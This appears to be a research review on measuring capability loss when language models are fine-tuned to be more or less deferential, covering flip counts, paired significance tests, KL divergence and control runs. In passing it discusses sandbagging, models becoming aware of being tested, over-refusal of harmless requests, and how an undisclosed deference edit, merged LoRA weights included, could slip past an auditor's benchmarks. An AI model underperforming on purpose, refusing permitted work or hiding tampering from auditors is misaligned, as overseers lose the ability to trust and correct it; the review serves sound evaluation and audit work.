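# Measuring capability loss after fine-tuning a language model's deference and obedience

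## What is a deference edit, and what could it cost a model?

In *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-13B Chat, an open chat model from Meta, to keep a correct answer when the user objects with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The original model's replies to this objection nearly always included an apology, and it kept only 18.89% of its correct answers. After brief fine-tuning of all 13 billion weights, it kept 84.06%. However, its score on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, fell from 33.89% to 25.32%, even though the training data included maths questions.

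A deference edit is a narrow fine-tune, meaning a brief round of further training on one kind of example. It is meant to make a model yield more or less readily to users, instructions or operators (the businesses that build a model into a product). A developer may want a chatbot that stops agreeing with its users' mistakes, a customer may want a more obedient one, and an attacker may want a copy that obeys the wrong people. All of them are trying to change a disposition (what the model tends to do), but the training may also reduce capability (what the model can do when it tries). Researchers have run few direct tests of this, so much of the evidence comes from related edits, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests or to write more warmly.

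### Forms of the edit

Many deference edits aim to reduce sycophancy, which is agreeing with a user's stated view or challenge when the model would otherwise answer differently. Chen and colleagues' edit had this aim, as did the one that Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) studied in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*. Their results show why "yields less" is a poor description of success. A model should hold firm when the user merely insists, but it should change a wrong answer when the user supplies evidence. Ma and colleagues measured the two separately. After they trained Llama-3.1-8B to resist pressure on a fact-checking dataset, the rate at which it abandoned correct answers dropped by 32.9 percentage points, but the rate at which it corrected wrong answers after seeing a reference passage also dropped, by 53.7 points. That is a serious loss for an assistant that has to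 read documents, and a test made only of single questions would not detect it.

The same kind of training can also make a model more deferential. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained three open models to adopt various personas, including a sycophantic one that always agrees, praises the user excessively and excuses their mistakes. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that fine-tuning models of several sizes on sycophantic data made three of the four models significantly more likely to recognise that someone was testing them. This could interfere with attempts to measure capability loss, though it isn't a capability loss itself.

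Stricter obedience to system instructions is a less obvious case, because it makes a model defer more to the operator and less to a user who tries to override the operator. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini to follow an instruction hierarchy, a fixed order of trust in which system messages come first, followed by messages from the developer, messages from the user, and text returned by tools such as a search engine. Under their rule, the model starts with every possible response and goes through the roles in order of trust, keeping only the responses that satisfy each role's instructions. It ignores any instruction that would leave no acceptable response. For example, a user who asks for French gets French unless the system message requires English.

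The broadest kind of deference edit trains a model to take on a subordinate character. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) wrote a "Subordinate" constitution, a list of principles that includes obedience, acceptance of an assigned function and recognition of human authority. They used it to revise a model's answers and then trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, on 1,000 examples. Half of the examples concerned harmful requests, so this edit mixes deference with safety refusals, and any capability loss could come from either.

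Every edit also starts from a model that already yields to some degree. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) examined 13 checkpoints, or saved stages of training, in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. Every base model (a model not yet trained as an assistant) already followed claims that the user put in the prompt. Base models mostly did not drop an answer when the user objected, but every later checkpoint did. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) followed 741 checkpoints of 30 open models and found both habits before assistant training in most of the models. They wrote the model's first answer themselves and asked mainly about moral judgements, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies' results.

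Huang and Cai also had to account for verdicts that change without pressure. At one early stage of OLMo-3 7B, the model changed its verdict 46% of the time after a neutral remark. Researchers who don't compare against neutral remarks will count this instability as deference.

### Three ways to train the change in

In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer collects prompts and the responses the model should give, then adjusts the weights to make each word fragment of those responses more probable. Chen and colleagues used dialogues in which the assistant, when challenged, keeps a correct first answer but apologises for a wrong one and revises it. The model learns from everything in the examples, including their length, tone and layout.

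Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected, and makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does this straight from the pairs, without a separate scoring model. Ma and colleagues built their pairs from each model's own behaviour before the edit. Maiya and colleagues had a larger model answer in character to produce the chosen responses, and used the untrained student's ordinary answers as the rejected ones.

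In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a grader scores them, and the update makes high-scoring responses more likely. The grader can be a second model trained on human rankings, or a short program. Guo and colleagues used a program, and also ran an attacker model that kept generating new ways to make the model being trained disobey. A known risk is that the model learns a shortcut that earns the reward without the intended behaviour. For example, a model that refuses whenever a password appears will protect the password, but it will also refuse people who are entitled to it.

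### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Whichever method supplies the training signal, the trainer must also decide which weights may move. Full fine-tuning lets all of them change. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to each chosen layer:

W' = W + (α/r)BA

Here W is one of the model's original weight matrices and W' is the matrix the edited model uses. B is a tall, thin matrix and A is a short, wide one, and their product has the same shape as W. The rank r is the number of independent directions in which the update can change the matrix, and the constant α scales the update. B starts at zero, so the edited model is identical to the original when training begins.

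For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning can adjust 4,096 × 4,096 numbers, about 16.8 million. LoRA with a rank of 16 trains 4,096 × 16 numbers in B and 16 × 4,096 in A, for a total of 131,072, or 1/128 as many.

LoRA doesn't necessarily do 128 times less damage, because the product BA is itself a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and can alter every entry of W. The rank restricts the pattern of those changes but not their size. A model can also learn a narrow behaviour at low rank. *LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments by the AI company Thinking Machines, found that LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, and that in reinforcement learning it did so even at rank 1.

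Hu and colleagues point out that the trainer can add BA into W once and store the sum. The merged model then runs as fast as an ordinary one and has no separate adapter for someone inspecting it later to find.

### Forgetting and alignment tax

Forgetting means that a model, after further training, can no longer do something it could do before. Training on any kind of data can cause it. The problem is much older than language models. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) traces the severe form, catastrophic forgetting, to research on neural networks from 1989.

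The narrower term, alignment tax, means the capability lost as a side effect of training a model's behaviour or values. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied it to InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained first on written demonstrations and then by reinforcement learning on human preferences. Human raters preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's about 85% of the time. During reinforcement learning, however, scores fell on reading comprehension, a common-sense test and French-to-English translation. Mixing in updates on the kind of text GPT-3 was originally trained on recovered much of the loss, and raters liked the answers just as well.

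The metaphor appeared slightly earlier in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), which has a section on alignment "taxes/bonuses". It tests whether a prompt that casts the model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant lowers its scores. The prompt lowered the scores of small models but raised those of the two largest, with 13 and 52 billion parameters. A tax can therefore be negative, and Ma and colleagues saw the same with a deference edit. Their anti-pressure training lowered Llama-3.1-8B's plain accuracy by 5.7 points on one dataset and raised it by 7.8 on another.

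### What a lower score can mean

When a score drops after an edit, the model may have lost the ability, or it may still have the ability but fail to use it. A test score can't separate the two. Palit and colleagues trained a model on two sets of invented biographies, then fine-tuned it on new biographies that overlapped only with the second set. Recall of the first set collapsed. As training continued without the old facts, much of that recall came back, and only later did it decline for good. The early collapse came from a common shift in all the old representations. Subtracting the shift removed the collapse, so the facts were still in the network. Because these edits were to factual knowledge, they show that a network can retain facts it fails to recall, but not how often a deference edit causes this kind of failure.

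A score can also drop because the model has become less willing to do a task. The refusals in Guo and colleagues' password example would lower a score on any task that mentions passwords, even though the model could do the task. Some models also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applies a check that neuropsychologists use on patients who may be feigning. On a multiple-choice test, someone who doesn't know the answers scores about as well as a guesser, and scoring reliably worse requires some knowledge of the answers. But small models told to underperform mostly favoured a particular position in the list of options rather than avoiding the right answer, so a score near chance doesn't prove ignorance.

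A score may also drop because the format of the answers has changed. Most benchmarks use a program that looks for the answer in a set place and marks a correct answer wrong if it appears elsewhere. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) gives an unusually clear example, from an edit that taught models to reason in Greek. All 12 fine-tuned versions scored lower on common sense, by 3.0 points, which looked like forgetting. When the researchers asked the same questions again and constrained the form of the answer, the loss became a gain of 1.7 points.

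Some format failures, though, are real losses of capability. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning raised a model's maths correctness from 40.6% to 65.0% but lowered its score on problems that also imposed format rules from 50.1% to 21.3%. Users ask for specific formats, and the fine-tuned model had become much worse at following them.

One of Chen and colleagues' results looks like a format problem. After the same anti-sycophancy training, Mistral-7B's score on StrategyQA, a test of yes-or-no questions, fell from 65.76% to 8.21%. Random guessing would score about 50%, and a model that had only lost the ability to reason should score near that. So either the edited model was reliably picking the wrong answer or, more plausibly, the scoring program was failing to find a yes or a no in most of its replies. The untouched Llama-2-7B scored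 only 37.03% on the same test, which suggests that the scoring was already missing some answers before any editing. The fall in GSM8K at the start is harder to interpret. It could be lost arithmetic, a change in how the model lays out its final number, or both, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

### Two practical questions

Whoever makes a deference edit needs to know what the model lost, and in which of these senses. Guo and colleagues' results show that the losses can be uneven. After the obedience training, GPT-5-Mini's scores on hard science and maths questions held steady, but its chat answers beat those of an older OpenAI model 66% of the time, down from 71%.

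People who receive a model, by contrast, want to know whether capability loss would reveal the edit. Tampering is an unauthorised or undisclosed change to a model's behaviour through further training. A buyer or auditor who suspects it might compare the copy's scores with those of a reference model, the trusted original, but this only works if the edit causes a visible loss. Chen and colleagues' full fine-tune did. Maiya and colleagues, who used LoRA at rank 64, report little to no effect on common benchmarks. This suggests that a developer can make such an edit with little loss, but also that an auditor who relies on those benchmarks could miss it. The loss would also have to look different from the damage that innocent fine-tuning does. For example, a customer who trains a model only on maths problems can severely damage its instruction-following without meaning to change its deference.

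## How is lost capability measured?

Most studies of fine-tuning measure capability loss as the change in average accuracy on a benchmark. Suppose a developer gives a model 1,000 multiple-choice questions before and after a deference edit, and the number it gets right falls from 700 to 690. The model could have lost 10 right answers and gained none, or lost 80 and gained 70. Accuracy falls from 70% to 69% in both cases, but the edit changed whether the model was right on 10 questions in the first case and 150 in the second.

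### Flips

A flip is a question whose answer changes from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, after the edit. To count flips, the developer has to keep the result for every question and compare the two runs line by line. Suppose the comparison comes out like this:

| | Edited model right | Edited model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Original right** | 620 | 80 |
| **Original wrong** | 70 | 230 |

The flip rate is 15%, although accuracy moved by only one point.

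Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, proposed using flips to judge compressed models. Compression makes a model cheaper to run, usually by storing its weights with fewer bits. It is only an analogy for a deference edit, because compression is meant to preserve a model's behaviour and its errors push in no particular direction, whereas a deference edit pushes the model in a chosen one. However, there is a large public record of models' answers to the same questions before and after compression.

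Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 comparisons from that record, covering models from 1.3 billion to 405 billion parameters. The median flip rate was 12.0%, about five times the median change in accuracy (2.2 points). Compression left accuracy unchanged in 145 of the comparisons, but in 128 of those the original and compressed models got different questions right. In the most extreme case, a test of 198 questions, 34 right answers became wrong and 34 wrong answers became right.

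Dutta and colleagues attribute the balance between gains and losses to near-ties. A small disturbance changes an answer mainly when the model's top two options have almost the same probability, and the model is more often wrong on those questions. When they compressed Llama-2-70B Chat to 4 bits, 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones changed on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects. A wrong answer to a four-option question can change and still be wrong, but enough of them became right to offset the losses. A deference edit will show the same balance only to the extent that it acts like a random disturbance. An edit that wiped out one skill would cause many losses and few gains.

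Losses and gains can also cancel out in fine-tuning. Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 256 medical exam questions and then tested it on four unrelated benchmarks. On average, 3.56% of the answers went from right to wrong and 3.61% from wrong to right, so accuracy rose by 0.05 percentage points. They also report retention, the share of originally right answers that stay right. In the worked example, retention is 620 out of 700, or 88.6%.

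A rising score can also hide losses. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 models fine-tuned for reasoning with the models they came from. One of them, OpenR1-Qwen-7B, improved from 42.5% to 56.6% on a set of olympiad problems, but its answers to 9.2% of the problems went from right to wrong. Across the 13 models, the average loss ranged from 6.1% to 16.0% of the questions.

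Li and colleagues also looked for what they call temporal forgetting, in which a model solves a problem at some point during training but not at the end. They trained Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning and saved eight checkpoints. The final model solved 73.8% of the problems in MATH-500, a maths test, while at least one checkpoint solved 89.6%. The gap was much wider on GPQA, a four-option science test, at 33.8% against 74.7%. But the GPQA gap is weak evidence of forgetting, because a model that guessed at random at all eight checkpoints would be right at least once on 90% of the questions. Luck explains much less of the gap on MATH-500, which isn't multiple choice.

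### Allowing for lucky guesses

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, estimate how many flips come from guessing and subtract them. They suppose that a model either knows the answer to a question or picks one of the k options at random. With four options, there should be one lucky guess for every three unlucky ones. If the accuracy is a, the share of questions that the model gets right by luck is therefore:

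x = (1 − a)/(k − 1)

In the worked example, the original model got 300 questions wrong, so it probably guessed another 100 correctly. It knew 600 answers, not 700.

A lucky guess turns into apparent forgetting when the edited model gets the same question wrong. Harmon and colleagues estimate how often this happens by multiplying the share of lucky guesses before the edit by the error rate after it:

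F_chance = (1 − a_before)/(k − 1) × (1 − a_after)

They subtract this from the raw forgetting F, which is the share of all questions that went from right to wrong, and treat any negative result as zero:

F_true = max(F − F_chance, 0)

In the example, raw forgetting is 8% and the chance term is (0.30/3) × 0.31, or 3.1%, so adjusted forgetting is 4.9%. Subtracting the same chance term from the 7% raw gains leaves adjusted gains of 3.9%, so the net loss is still one percentage point. The original model could answer only 60% of the questions without relying on chance, and the edit removed that ability for about 8% of them.

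The multiplication is valid only if a lucky guess before the edit is independent of whether the model gets that question wrong afterwards. This is doubtful, and the error could go either way. Models guess on the questions they find hard, so they should miss more than 31% of those the next time. Suppose the model knows the same 600 answers both times and guesses afresh on the other 400. If it guesses 100 of them right the first time and misses three-quarters of those the second time, guessing would explain 75 of the 80 lost answers, but the formula gives only 31.

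However, a model may repeat the same guesses each time it is run. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran Llama-3.1-8B twice on 25,282 questions with identical settings, and only 1.3% of the results flipped. If a model mostly repeats its lucky guesses, even 3.1% is too much to subtract. Researchers can check this by asking the original model each question several times. If they don't, they should report the raw figure alongside the adjusted one.

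Even with the correction, Harmon and colleagues found large losses and gains that nearly cancelled out in the average. They compared the base version of Llama-3.1-8B with its instruction-tuned version, which Meta had trained to act as an assistant, a much broader change than a deference edit. The adjusted losses came to 10.8% of the questions and the adjusted gains to 11.4%. In the category they call culture, which consists of questions about sports and film recommendations, losses were 25.3% and gains were 3.9%.

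The adjusted figure still counts format failures as forgetting. Harmon and colleagues found that some models trained on code answered with a number when the question asked for the letter next to it. Singh changed only the rule for extracting the final answer from one model's unchanged output, and its GSM8K score rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. A study of a deference edit should fix the extraction rule before training starts and count unreadable answers separately from wrong ones.

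### Is the drop real?

Since both models answer the same questions, the right test is a paired one. The standard choice is McNemar's test, from 1947, which Kübler and colleagues adapted for language models. It uses only the questions that flipped. If the edit did no net harm, each flip is as likely to be a gain as a loss, like a coin toss. With b losses and c gains, the distance from an even split, in standard errors, is:

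z = (b − c)/√(b + c)

With 80 losses and 70 gains, the difference is 10/√150, or 0.82, standard errors. By convention, a difference counts as detectable at about 1.96 standard errors. Chance alone would produce 80 or more losses out of 150 flips about 23% of the time, so this result is not good evidence that the edited model is worse.

Treating the two runs as unrelated samples makes a real drop even harder to detect. In the example, the standard error would be about 2.1 points, versus 1.2 for the paired comparison.

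The number of questions needed to detect a given drop depends on the flip rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true drop of δ when the flip rate is p, a study needs about this many questions:

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × p/δ²

At a flip rate of 15%, a two-sided test needs about 11,800 questions to detect a one-point drop. A one-sided test, which checks only for losses, needs about 9,300. At a flip rate of 5%, the two-sided test would need about 3,900.

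Tests of deference edits are often far smaller than this. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) includes a comparison run in which fine-tuning on synthetic data cut the sycophancy of SmolLM, a small open model, from 24% to 1% on 100 test questions. That is enough questions to detect an effect of that size, but too few to measure side effects. At a flip rate of 15%, a loss of up to about 7.6 points would be indistinguishable from noise.

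A high flip rate isn't itself evidence of harm. Kübler and colleagues tested two compressed versions of Llama-3.1-8B. One flipped 8.7% of the results with no net loss, while the other flipped 9.0% and lost 0.79 points. That loss was clearly detectable on 25,282 questions because more of the flips were losses than gains.

Kübler and colleagues also suggest saving money by dropping questions that never flip, since these add nothing to the test. To find them, they ran the original model ten times on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with some randomness in its answers. Of the 12,032 questions, 5,604 came out the same every time. The rest contained 2,116 of the 2,472 flips that one compressed model later produced. This shortcut is riskier for a deference edit. If training destroys a skill that the original model had mastered, the losses will be among the questions it always got right, which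 the shortcut drops.

A researcher who tests 20 benchmarks separately at the usual 5% threshold should expect about one false alarm. Pooling all the questions into one test avoids this, but it can hide a serious loss on a small benchmark. Kübler and colleagues therefore also test the largest standardised drop on any one benchmark, using simulation to estimate how large that drop would be by chance across the whole set.

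Failing to detect a loss doesn't show that there was none. Singh recommends an equivalence test to support a claim that an edit is harmless. The researcher first declares a margin, such as two points, and then checks whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside that margin in both directions. In the worked example, the interval runs from a loss of 3.0 points to a gain of 1.0, so the study can neither show a loss nor rule out a loss of more than two points.

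Singh's formula gives about 2,300 questions for a two-point margin when the flip rate is 15% and the true difference is zero. That is too few for the intended 80% chance of success, because the test has to rule out differences beyond the margin in both directions. Accounting for both raises the number to about 3,200. Singh also checked 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original and found that none had a margin declared in advance.

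### KL divergence

Flips register a change only when it crosses the line between right and wrong. KL divergence picks up any change in the model's output probabilities. At each point in a text, a language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). If p is the original model's set of probabilities and q is the edited model's, the divergence at that point is:

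D(p‖q) = Σ p(v) [log p(v) − log q(v)]

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities match, and it grows as the edited model gives lower probabilities to tokens that the original favoured. Researchers usually average it over many positions.

The divergence D depends on the order of the two models. Suppose that, after a user objects, the original model starts its reply with an apology half the time and the edited model does so 1% of the time. If these are the only two outcomes, apology or no apology, D(original‖edited) is 1.61 and D(edited‖original) is 0.64. The first is larger because the original model often gives a reply that the edited model very rarely gives.

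The choice of text matters even more. A large divergence on conversations where a user challenges the model may only mean that the edit worked, but on maths problems or translation it means that the edit changed behaviour it was not meant to change. A study of deference should report results for the two kinds of text separately, because a single average would mix the intended change with the side effects.

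Researchers also have to decide which token positions to count. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026), a paper on compressed models, counts only the response tokens, because the model never has to write the prompt. For example, if the divergence is 0.10 on a 100-token answer and 0.01 on a 900-token prompt, averaging over all 1,000 tokens gives 0.019, which hides most of the change in the answer. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) uses only the first predicted token. That may be enough if the answer is a single letter, but it will miss a change in the middle of a long explanation.

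Which model wrote the text also matters. *Features as Rewards* (2026) computes the divergence once on the original model's text and once on the trained model's text, reversing the order of the two models for the second. The two measurements can reveal different problems. On the original model's text, the trained model only has to predict the next token of an answer it didn't write, so a mistake it would have made in the first line can't affect the rest. The trained model's own text includes such mistakes and whatever follows from them.

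Whatever the text, KL divergence measures distance and not damage. A model that has improved will also have moved away from the original. Dutta and colleagues found that KL divergence and flips rise together almost perfectly across compressed models on MMLU, with a rank correlation of 0.98, but neither number tells a researcher whether the model got worse. (Whether KL divergence can predict forgetting is a separate question, and checking whether the model's confidence is still justified takes another measure, calibration error.)

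### Control runs

Even when a study has measured a real loss, the deference signal may not be the cause, because the model also learns from everything else in the training examples. Only further runs can separate these effects.

Measurement starts with running the original model twice, with the same prompts, settings and scoring program as the edited one. In Kübler and colleagues' tests, 1.3% of results flipped on a plain rerun, and up to 2.8% flipped when they changed the hardware or the serving software. Flip rates in that range are not evidence that an edit had an effect.

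The next step is a neutral control, a copy of the model fine-tuned in the same way on comparable data without the deference signal. For an edit like Chen and colleagues', the control could train on the same questions and on dialogues of the same length in which the user asks for an explanation of the answer instead of objecting to it. If the edited model loses four points on maths and the control loses three, the deference signal accounts for only one of the four.

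Fine-tuning can have strong unintended effects. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that models became substantially more harmful in every case it tested, including after training on Dolly, a general set of instructions and answers. This finding concerns safety behaviour rather than capability, but capability measurements need a control for the same reason. Without one, a researcher would attribute a side effect of fine-tuning to whatever the data was supposed to teach.

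The control also has to match the source of the training answers. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes training models to resist a user who suggests a wrong answer. In the main runs, the model trained on answers it had just given to the same questions without the suggestion. A comparison run used older answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker model. A model that learns to imitate weaker answers may get worse for reasons unrelated to deference. The same work used MMLU with the user's suggestion added to measure sycophancy and without it to measure capability. This design is convenient but can detect only the losses that show up in multiple-choice questions.

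A third copy should get the opposite edit. If the main edit trains the model to keep its position, this one trains it to yield, using the same dialogues with different final replies. The table below shows how a researcher could read the results, using invented changes in a maths score, in percentage points.

| Trained to yield less | Neutral control | Trained to yield more | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
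| −4 | −4 | −4 | Fine-tuning on this kind of data causes the loss |
| −4 | 0 | −4 | Changing deference in either direction causes the loss |
| −4 | 0 | +4 | The score itself depends on how deferential the model is |

In the last row, the edit may not have affected the model's maths ability. For example, a less deferential model might ignore the instructions on how to format its answer. The same runs would also suit related edits, such as the warmth training that *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) applied to five models.

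### Random seeds

Each of these copies also depends on its random seed, which sets the order of the training examples and, in LoRA, the starting values of the matrix A. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* reports three training runs of the same LoRA configuration that differed only in the seed. The resulting copies scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on a Greek reasoning test. The low-scoring copy also failed to give its final answer in the requested form on 41% of the questions, against 10% and 3% for the others, so formatting may explain part of the gap.

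That work gives a formula for the number of runs needed to compare two training recipes. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of σ, then detecting a true difference of Δ with 90% probability takes about this many runs of each recipe:

n = 2 × [(1.96 + 1.28) × σ/Δ]²

The standard deviation in the Greek experiment was 4.4 points. With that much noise, detecting a difference of 6.3 points would take 11 runs of each recipe, and detecting a difference of one point would take about 400. These figures rest on only three runs, one of them far from the other two. Other models may vary much less, but a researcher can't know that without training several copies.

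Adding test questions doesn't show whether the training recipe usually makes models worse, because the next seed might give a copy with no loss. With 11,800 questions, a paired test can show that one particular copy is worse than the original, which is what an auditor with a single suspicious copy needs.

Seeds also change individual answers even when average accuracy is stable. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, applied full fine-tuning to RoBERTa-large, an older and much smaller language model, with five different seeds. On a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy stayed close to 85%, but pairs of copies disagreed on about 5% of the answers on average. So if an edited model and its neutral control disagree on 5% of the questions, the seed alone might explain the disagreement.

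### Comparing methods at equal strength

Researchers often want to know which training method causes the least capability loss. The comparison is fair only if each method has changed the model's deference by the same amount, since a method can cause little loss simply because it hardly changes the model.

An experiment by Cho and colleagues, on medical questions rather than deference, shows why a smaller loss can be hard to interpret. They trained Qwen3-4B on a fixed total of 256 examples. When all 256 were medical, the worst loss on the unrelated benchmarks was 1.56 points. When they replaced 59 of them with practice on older tasks, the worst loss fell to 0.68 points, but the improvement on medical questions also fell, from 1.17 points to 0.49. Mixing in older tasks may protect old abilities, or it may simply have taught the model less.

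To compare methods of changing deference, researchers could set a target, such as the model keeping 80% of its right answers when a user objects, and measure the capability lost when each method reaches it. For a fuller comparison, they could save checkpoints during training and plot capability loss against the change in deference. One method is better than another if it causes less capability loss at every level of deference that matters to the developer.

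Each method also needs a suitable learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step. Cho and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to classify a text's stance. At their lowest learning rate, the model gained 12.0 points on the new task and kept 97.0% of its earlier correct answers on the unrelated benchmarks. At a rate 100 times higher, it lost 2.1 points on the new task and kept only 32.9% of those answers. If a researcher tested one method at its best rate and another at a rate this poor, the difference in results would reflect the tuning rather than the methods.

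## How far do standard benchmarks fall when deference is retrained?

In most published experiments, changing a model's deference lowered its scores on general knowledge and reasoning benchmarks by less than three points, and some changes raised them. The largest credible drops, of 12 to 24 points, came when researchers trained a model to imitate answers that another model had written. However, most of these experiments taught models to defer less to users, and several measured capability with a single multiple-choice test.

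### Training a model on its own answers

The most detailed figures come from *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, in which Irpan, Turner and colleagues trained five Google models to ignore a user's wrong suggestion. They paired each ordinary multiple-choice question (the clean prompt) with a version that adds a user's remark favouring a wrong option (the biased prompt). Consistency training teaches the model to treat the two alike.

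The token version fine-tunes the model to give the same answer to the biased prompt as it gave to the clean one, so nobody has to supply the correct answer. If the model answered the clean prompt incorrectly, it learns to repeat its own mistake instead of adopting the user's.

The activation version works on what happens inside the model while it reads the prompt, before it writes anything. At each position t in the text, each layer l of the network produces a list of numbers called an activation. Training reduces the distance between the edited model's activations on the biased prompt, h(biased), and the original model's activations on the clean one, h₀(clean):

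L = average over t and l of ‖h(biased) − h₀(clean)‖²

The average covers only the ending that the two prompts share. Both versions changed only the weights in the attention blocks, which relate each word to earlier ones. Full fine-tuning can change more of the model.

The token version raised MMLU scores on all four Gemma models by 0.1 to 1.8 points and made them about 10 to 13 points better at avoiding the user's wrong option. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the strongest of the five models, avoided the wrong option 89.2% of the time, up from 86.0%, but its MMLU score fell from 90.3% to 89.1%. The activation version changed MMLU scores more. Gemma 3 27B gained 1.9 points, while Gemma 2 2B lost 2.4 and Gemini lost 2.5.

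The token version probably lowered MMLU performance slightly in the copy of Gemini tested, although Irpan and colleagues conclude that it did no harm. The original model got 9.7% of the questions wrong and the edited model 10.9%, and the confidence intervals around their scores overlap slightly. The width of those intervals implies about 8,000 questions. If both models answered the same questions, a paired test is possible, and at most 20.6% of the results (the sum of the two error rates) can have flipped. Even at that flip rate, the drop would be about 2.4 standard errors.

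The Gemma models may have improved partly through practice, since the training questions came from other question-answering tests. Irpan and colleagues suggest that the activation version of the training may simply prepare a model for multiple-choice questions. A neutral control trained on the clean prompts would have shown how much of the gain was unrelated to sycophancy, but they didn't run one.

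For each method, they also tried several learning rates and reported the run with the best combination of sycophancy avoidance and MMLU accuracy on validation data. A careful developer would do the same, so the results are a fair guide to what such a developer can achieve, but not to what happens when someone trains a model without these checks.

A related experiment in the same work gives a hint of the difference. Irpan and colleagues also trained models to keep refusing harmful requests when a user disguises them. They selected these runs by how the models handled harmful and harmless requests, without looking at MMLU. Gemini scored 85.4% on MMLU, 4.9 points below the untrained model. The two scores appear in separate tables, so this comparison assumes the test was the same. The training data also differed.

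### Training a model to obey the operator

Guo and colleagues' obedience training raised GPT-5-Mini's average score from 84.1% to 94.1% on 16 tests of ranking instructions by source and related safety problems. They report "minimal capability regression", based on four other tests. The model's score stayed at 83% on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the GPQA science test, and rose from 93% to 94% on AIME 2024, a maths competition. Its win rate in chat against an older OpenAI model fell by five points, and a score designed to reflect users' preferences about style fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

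The two tests that held steady, GPQA Diamond and AIME 2024, are small, with 198 and 30 questions. If 10% of answers switch between right and wrong, a single run of GPQA Diamond has an 80% chance of detecting a drop only when the drop is about six points or more. Outsiders can't repeat the chat comparison because it uses a private set of questions that resemble real ChatGPT conversations. Guo and colleagues give no margins of error for any of the four tests.

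The training also included a small number of capability tasks, such as writing and using tools, to prevent losses, so the results show how much capability is lost to obedience training with that protection in place. The obedience data included harmless requests rewritten to look forbidden, and the model lost reward if it refused them. A version trained without these examples scored 83.1% instead of 95.0% on avoiding needless refusals, and 61.3% instead of 77.3% on helpfulness in safety-related conversations. A science test would not detect these drops, which reflect the model's willingness to help.

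In *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) trained five smaller open models for the same purpose and published more detail. They used 7,192 prompts, half of which contain a user request that conflicts with the system message. In one example, the system message requires at least eight highlighted sections and the user asks for an answer without special formatting. The model reasons about which instruction takes priority, and a program rewards it if its answer obeys the system message.

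On a test of conflicting instructions, the three smaller Qwen models scored 17 to 23 points higher with training than with only a written reminder that the system message comes first. The largest model, which already scored 91%, improved by 1.5 points. MMLU scores changed by less than half a point on all four models, and MATH-500 scores changed by between −0.6 and +2.2 points.

The MMLU score of the fifth model, Phi-4-mini-reasoning, rose from 49.3% to 54.1% after training. A few thousand formatting exercises probably didn't teach it enough about subjects like history or law to explain that gain. Before any training, the written reminder alone had already raised its score from 44.7% to 49.3%, which suggests that the score depends heavily on how the model responds to instructions. Better formatting could explain part of the gain after training.

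Zheng and colleagues also ran something close to a neutral control, training a copy of Qwen3-8B on the same prompts but assigning the rewards at random. Its MMLU score fell from 80.9% to 77.7% and its MATH-500 score from 93.4% to 91.0%, while the copy trained with the real reward scored 80.6% and 94.2%. In this case, the obedience signal did not cause a loss. Each copy was trained only once, so the random seed could account for part of the gap between them.

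### Imitating another model's answers

In comparison runs, Irpan and colleagues used target answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo to test for what they call capability staleness, the harm done by training on an older, weaker model's answers. Gemini's MMLU score fell from 90.3% to 66.4%. The training was meant to make the model avoid the user's wrong option more often, but it did so 81.4% of the time, down from 86.0%.

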